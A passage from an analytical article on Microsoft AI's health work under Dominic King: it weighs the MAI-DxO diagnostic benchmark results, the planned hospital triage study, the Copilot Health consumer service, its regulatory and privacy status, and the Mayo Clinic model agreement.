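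King and Nori acknowledged that the doctors in their study had worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI, and that MAI-DxO still needed testing on everyday illness. They described it as "not yet approved for clinical use" and said approval would require safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. They also wanted evidence from real clinics and suitable governance, and called testing with health organisations "an essential step before any broader roll out". They presented AI as a complement to doctors, whose job also includes handling ambiguity and building trust with patients and families. The preprint raised the possibility of smartphone triage for the public, provided that safety, regulatory clearance and data privacy were demonstrably in place.

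These conditions are sensible and fit what King told MPs in 2018, but they are loose because King and Nori didn't say what sort of study would be enough. The 2019 article King co-signed had at least named randomised trials as the gold standard.

Suleyman described the result less carefully, writing in November 2025 that "human doctors max out at about 20%", according to *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’* in Becker's Hospital Review. 20% was the average for generalists working without references, and the best of them reached 41%.

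### How the comparison changes the headline

The 2025 study's selection of doctors and cases was a deeper problem than the restrictions it placed on the doctors. It included no specialists, although a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to one. It also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find disease in people who had none.

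The *Science* paper addresses the first criticism. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO, now using OpenAI's GPT-5, solved about 83% of the journal cases. Doctors solved about 22% without references and about 36% with them, still far below MAI-DxO.

Microsoft also added 325 cases from emergency patients to test the system on less unusual illnesses. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% correctly and the doctors 47%. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the resulting ratios, which fall from 3.7 to 1.7. The table adds the 2025 result and a comparison with GPT-5 alone.

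| Cases | MAI-DxO compared with | MAI-DxO | Comparison group | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal cases, 2025 | Doctors without references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.7 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | Doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | Doctors | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 83.2% | 78.9% | 1.05 |

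The 1.7 figure is probably the most useful of these for judging ordinary hospital work, and it is still a big difference. But the emergency cases only partly address the complaint about rare diseases. The Express Tribune describes their source as a database of emergency room admissions. If so, it probably leaves out many patients whom doctors examined and sent home, and the question of false alarms remains unanswered.

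The 2026 results do not address the criticism, which 박 notes TechCrunch raised again, that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. Nori and colleagues had reasonably argued for using generalists, since no single specialist could cover the whole range of diseases in the journal. They also asked whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. Microsoft has so far published only the comparison with single doctors.

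That choice matters because Suleyman called the result a step towards medical superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied the *Science* paper, and TechCrunch covered the announcement and interviewed Suleyman and King. A Ukrainian version of the coverage, Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), reports that Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform today's strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and in coordinating care at every stage. A generalist working alone on a text simulation is a much weaker comparator than the strongest human-led health system. SDBench also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't test treatment or coordination.

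### How much comes from the orchestrator

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors comes from the underlying language model, which Microsoft did not make. GPT-5 alone, with a short plain prompt, solved 78.9% of the journal cases, and the orchestrator added 4.3 percentage points. GPT-5 therefore accounts for about 43 points of the 47-point lead over the doctors with references.

Сизов reports that the orchestrator made little difference to GPT-5's accuracy or costs on the emergency cases. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 85% on these cases with or without the orchestrator. The 80% against 47% result is good evidence that strong language models can beat generalists in this simulation, but it is hardly evidence that the panel of virtual doctors helps.

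The panel helps more on hard cases and with weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, went from 46.4% to almost 69% on the journal cases. GPT-5.5 rose from 72% to nearly 87%, at a slightly lower cost. The 72% is a bit odd, because the older GPT-5 scored higher when it also worked alone. Perhaps the plain prompt suits GPT-5.5 badly. The 2025 prompt did little more than tell the model to order tests, ask questions and reach a diagnosis. If Microsoft used something similar in 2026, a better single prompt might have produced part of the gain without the panel.

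Some individual cases suggest that the panel's structure is useful. DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disorders, ordered a string of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass and lack of fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. In a case from the 2025 preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795, while o3 alone spent $3,431, including a brain scan, and got it wrong. Microsoft chose these examples, so they don't show how often the panel helps.

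MAI-DxO's clearest contribution is to reduce testing. On the journal cases, it cut GPT-5's average cost from $8,409 to $5,430, which was still more than the $4,725 for doctors with references. When Microsoft let the panel see estimated prices and cancel tests, the panel solved 80.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,241. That was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone, at about a quarter of the cost.

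All these sums are estimates of what the tests and visits would cost. Сизов wrongly describes them as the cost of running the AI, which Nori and colleagues put at about 15 cents a case in 2025. The estimates leave out costs such as patients' travel and the time doctors spend writing reports, and Nori and colleagues warned that prices vary between health systems.

Microsoft has said it will give researchers SDBench's evaluation code and its method of estimating costs, according to 박. Outsiders could then check some of these comparisons. Microsoft's offer goes further than Google's did in the dispute over its breast-screening model.

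### The study at Beth Israel Deaconess

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. The next step is a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One aim is to find out whether MAI-DxO can help with triage, deciding who in an emergency waiting room needs to see a doctor first.

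King told TechCrunch that patients will receive their normal care, from triage to the decision on whether they can safely go home. He said those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

The hospital study is a sound way to begin. It will test MAI-DxO on patients who are frightened, forget things or describe their symptoms badly, and on many who turn out to have nothing serious. The researchers can therefore measure false alarms for the first time and look for dangerous cases that the system would have given low priority. Since normal care continues, a bad recommendation should do little harm.

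The same protection limits what the study can prove. If doctors don't act on MAI-DxO's advice, the study can't show whether acting on it would have helped or harmed patients, or whether busy staff would trust the system too much or ignore it. King has seen this problem before with Streams, which helped staff recognise kidney injury but didn't clearly improve recovery.

Comparing the system's recommendations with a doctor's is difficult because the doctor may be wrong. Where the two disagree, the researchers will need to follow patients long enough to learn what they really had. Some of the sickest patients, for whom a triage error matters most, will also be unable to consent or to answer a computer's questions.

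Detecting rare harms also takes a large study. If a study of 1,000 patients found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Google tested AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system, at the same hospital first. DoNews describes a feasibility study, announced on 9 October 2026, in which 98 patients typed answers to AMIE's questions from home and then attended a clinic appointment. A doctor supervised every conversation live, and the clinician who saw the patient could read the transcript or a summary beforehand. AMIE could therefore influence patients' care, which Microsoft's design seems to avoid. But even if none of the 98 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%. Microsoft's study should be able to estimate that rate more precisely, since King expects it to be the largest of its kind.

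King also told TechCrunch that the technology is ready for real-world evaluation. The results on emergency cases support this, as does a design that leaves patients' treatment to their doctors. He went further, saying that by the end of the study there would be very strong evidence on whether such systems could be deployed more widely. The study could provide strong evidence on whether MAI-DxO gives accurate advice to real patients, but a later randomised trial would have to test whether patients do better when doctors use that advice.

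## Health AI used directly by the public, 2024 to 2026

King's earlier teams designed Streams and the breast cancer and kidney models for hospital staff, who could check the output against what they knew of the patient. In a consumer service, no clinician checks the answer. The patient describes the problem, reads the answer and decides whether to see a doctor, go to hospital or wait. If they leave out an important symptom, or the AI wrongly reassures them, nobody else may notice.

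Microsoft AI formed its consumer health team in November 2024. Fortune reported that Suleyman hired King and Christopher Kelly for it that December. Kelly was lead author on the 2019 article about evidence, which King co-signed.

In June 2025 King and Nori wrote that Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing and Copilot, handled over 50 million health-related sessions a day. They called search engines and AI companions "the new front line in healthcare". The figure includes ordinary web searches, such as those for an urgent-care clinic, so it is less striking than it sounds. Still, many people were already bringing Microsoft their health questions before it had a dedicated product for them.

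### What people ask

King is the last author of *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in January 2026. The study excluded work and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model summarised each conversation and sorted it into one of 12 categories. The researchers worked from the summaries. To check the sorting, clinical scientists labelled a separate sample that was open to human review. The researchers report that these labels agreed with the model's but give no figure.

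In about 40% of the conversations, people asked for general information, often about a particular treatment or disease. Nearly one in five conversations concerned personal symptoms, test results or conditions, and one in seven of those were about someone else, such as a child or parent. The true personal share may be higher, because someone who asks about metformin's side effects may well be taking it.

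In *Health Check*, a shorter account of the same research, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah (2026) reported that 10.9% of questions were about symptoms or test results and 5.8% were about finding or paying for care. People on phones asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate of those on desktop computers. Questions about emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health questions during the day to 5.2% at night.

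Microsoft's researchers suggest that people turn to AI when they can't reach a clinician. That is plausible, but the figures are shares of conversations, so part of the night-time rise could come from students and office workers logging off. The 50 million figure includes Bing, so a fifth of it, 10 million, can't be taken as the number of personal medical conversations Copilot has each day. The main limitation is that Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw what people asked, but not what they did next or whether the answers helped.

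### What Copilot Health does

Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March 2026, for English-speaking adults in the United States. By early June it was offering a preview to personal Microsoft 365 subscribers. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), a launch post that King co-signed, described the service as a separate, secure space within Copilot. Users can connect medical records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, readings from more than 50 kinds of wearable, and laboratory results from the testing company Function. Another company, HealthEx, retrieves the medical records.

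Copilot Health explains test results, looks for patterns in the data and suggests questions to ask a doctor. It links to its sources, shows answers written by Harvard Health and searches a directory of US clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers* describes a demonstration with a fictional patient, Margaret, who asked about her sleep. The system told her she was getting too little deep sleep, which could raise her cardiovascular risk, and asked when the trouble had started. It also listed her main health problems, including a recent heart attack, poorly controlled diabetes and high blood pressure.

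"We're not giving definitive diagnosis or definitive treatment plans," King told Fierce Healthcare, adding that the service gave "a lot of support around those areas". Excluding only "definitive" diagnoses and plans still allows a lot of advice that is close to what a doctor gives, such as explaining to someone who has just had a heart attack what her sleep might mean for her heart.

Microsoft's clinicians helped develop the product, and more than 230 outside physicians from over 24 countries advised on it. An independent body certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* (2026) pointed out in June that meeting this standard does not prove clinical accuracy, and that Microsoft had published no external, peer-reviewed evidence of accuracy or outcomes.

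Costa-Gomes and colleagues wrote that Microsoft does not class its Copilot Health evaluations as research on human subjects because it does not design them to test clinical hypotheses or produce generalisable knowledge. Companies often treat product testing this way, but it means the testing was never meant to supply the kind of evidence King and Kelly had called for in 2019.

Gross and colleagues promised that features based on research such as MAI-DxO would reach Copilot Health only after "rigorous clinical evaluations" and with clear labels. They did not define those evaluations or promise to publish them. The promise covers future features, but people were already signing up for the existing ones.

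Microsoft AI has also published values for its health work in *Our values in operation* (2026), which lists kindness, trust, quality, simplicity, safety and security, and evaluation. The company's Superintelligence team signed the document, which does not name King. Publishing an evaluation of Copilot Health would be the most direct way to act on the last value.

### Whether chatbots help people with symptoms

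The best evidence so far concerns other companies' chatbots, and it is not encouraging. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three chatbots or any other source they liked, then asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek.

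Bean and colleagues report that the chatbots' underlying models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without them. The models alone identified the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them.

The models tested, from OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, are now well out of date, and the participants were acting out an illness rather than worrying about their own. Newer systems may do much better, but a higher score on medical cases would not be enough to show it, because the old models already scored well at naming conditions without a member of the public involved. Copilot Health may have an advantage because it can read a user's records and ask follow-up questions. A randomised trial with members of the public could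 test whether these features help.

Triage is the more dangerous problem. In February, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's rival service (Healthcare Dive, 2026). The chatbot often underestimated how serious a condition was. In one case it advised a user with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the right advice was to go to an emergency department.

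King told reporters at HIMSS, a health technology conference in Las Vegas, that such errors were a serious concern for Microsoft and that it had a "multi-layered" approach to evaluation and safety, according to Healthcare Dive. That is a reasonable description of a process, but it doesn't show how often Copilot Health makes the same mistake.

Doctors cited in The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that people would book unnecessary appointments after seeing harmless patterns in their data. Microsoft AI says it designs its products to reduce anxiety. Arjun Manrai, who studies biomedical informatics at Harvard, thought helping people prepare for appointments was a good use of language models. This use is also safer than triage, because the patient is already going to see a doctor.

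### Why it may not count as a medical device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Software that a company intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease can be a device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. This helps explain why Microsoft's launch post ends by stating that Copilot Health is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Microsoft's question-and-answer page, *About Copilot Health*, calls it a "direct-to-consumer wellness product".

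A disclaimer does not by itself exempt software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can also consider how a company designs and advertises it. The same Microsoft page invites people to discuss "what your symptoms might mean", which is hard to describe as lifestyle advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but the exemption does not cover tools for patients. It applies only to software that advises health professionals who can review the basis for its recommendations.

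The Next Web reports that the FDA relaxed its rules on decision support linked to wearables at the start of 2026, so more AI health tools can reach consumers without FDA review. The publication also suggests that Microsoft's promise of clinical evaluation serves partly as a "regulatory buffer".

State authorities may take a stricter view. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) says that several state medical boards have begun examining whether AI health tools are practising medicine without a licence, and that the legal status of Copilot Health's interpretation of laboratory results is unclear. Microsoft's terms leave users to judge the output, but the firm expects courts to test such disclaimers when someone is harmed.

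The route to approval is still unsettled for AI that openly provides treatment. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, describes ADVOCATE, a three-year federal programme to build the first FDA-authorised AI agent that cares for heart patients around the clock. The programme also aims to make the FDA define a lasting way to authorise such systems.

King told Fierce Healthcare that doctors and health systems who had seen the product recognised the need to "have the quality and safety bars in place". He did not say how high those bars should be or who should set them.

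### Privacy outside HIPAA

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. At a briefing covered by The Next Web, King said that "HIPAA is not required for a direct-consumer experience like this", because people are using their own data. He added that Microsoft would announce updates on its HIPAA controls, but declined to say what they would be.

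Epstein Becker Green agrees that such services generally fall outside HIPAA. A record can therefore lose the law's protection when a patient moves it from a hospital to an app. Other rules may apply, including state privacy laws, the federal ban on deceptive business practices and a Federal Trade Commission rule requiring many health apps to tell users about data breaches. The firm also warns that one account holding medical records, wearable data and private conversations is an attractive target for hackers.

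The company's answer relies mainly on its own promises. Microsoft says it encrypts the data, keeps it apart from the rest of Copilot and does not use it to train AI models or target advertising. It also promises not to sell the data to insurers, employers or advertisers. King told Fierce Healthcare that Microsoft had actively decided to separate health conversations, and that it was well placed because "we have a lot of trust".

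Copilot Health stores conversations for 18 months by default, along with a profile of the user's health history and goals. It uses connected records and wearable data when needed but does not store them. However, anything from those records that comes up in a conversation stays there after the user disconnects the source. Users can delete their conversations and profile at any time.

King said at HIMSS, "This is my data, I can delete it," giving the example of a medicine that a patient no longer takes. Being able to delete data gives people control, but they could also delete something the system needs to answer safely.

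These are good promises, and regulators could act if Microsoft broke them. But Microsoft can change its terms for the future, whereas HIPAA would give users some protections that do not depend on the company's policies.

### The Mayo Clinic agreement

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group, announced that they would build an AI model for medicine. Mayo says it will supply clinical expertise and de-identified patient data, including records of the same patients over time, while Microsoft provides engineering and computing. Mayo will own the model and use it first in its own clinical environment. Microsoft plans to offer it afterwards to other organisations through its Azure cloud, and Microsoft AI expects it to improve Copilot Health too.

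Suleyman, not King, spoke for Microsoft in the announcement. He said that "frontier medical intelligence is around the corner", but in CNN's *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions* (2026) he expected it to take "many years" to make the model accurate enough for consumers and high-stakes health questions. Mayo's professionals will test the model first.

That is a sensible order, but Copilot Health, which uses other models, already takes questions about symptoms from the public. Some of those questions will be high-stakes, and the person asking may not realize it, for example when they have early signs of respiratory failure.

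Mayo owns the model, but it and Microsoft did not explain in their announcement who would hold the patient records or what access Microsoft's staff would have. They also did not say whether Mayo had told patients about the project or let them opt out. CNN reports that Mayo says it has anonymised the patient data for AI training.

HIPAA does not require patients' consent for the use of properly de-identified records. Mayo's arrangement should carry less privacy risk than the Royal Free's transfer of identifiable records to DeepMind, although detailed histories covering many years are harder to de-identify. But the Information Commissioner also criticised the Royal Free for not being open with patients, and removing names from Mayo's records does not address that concern.
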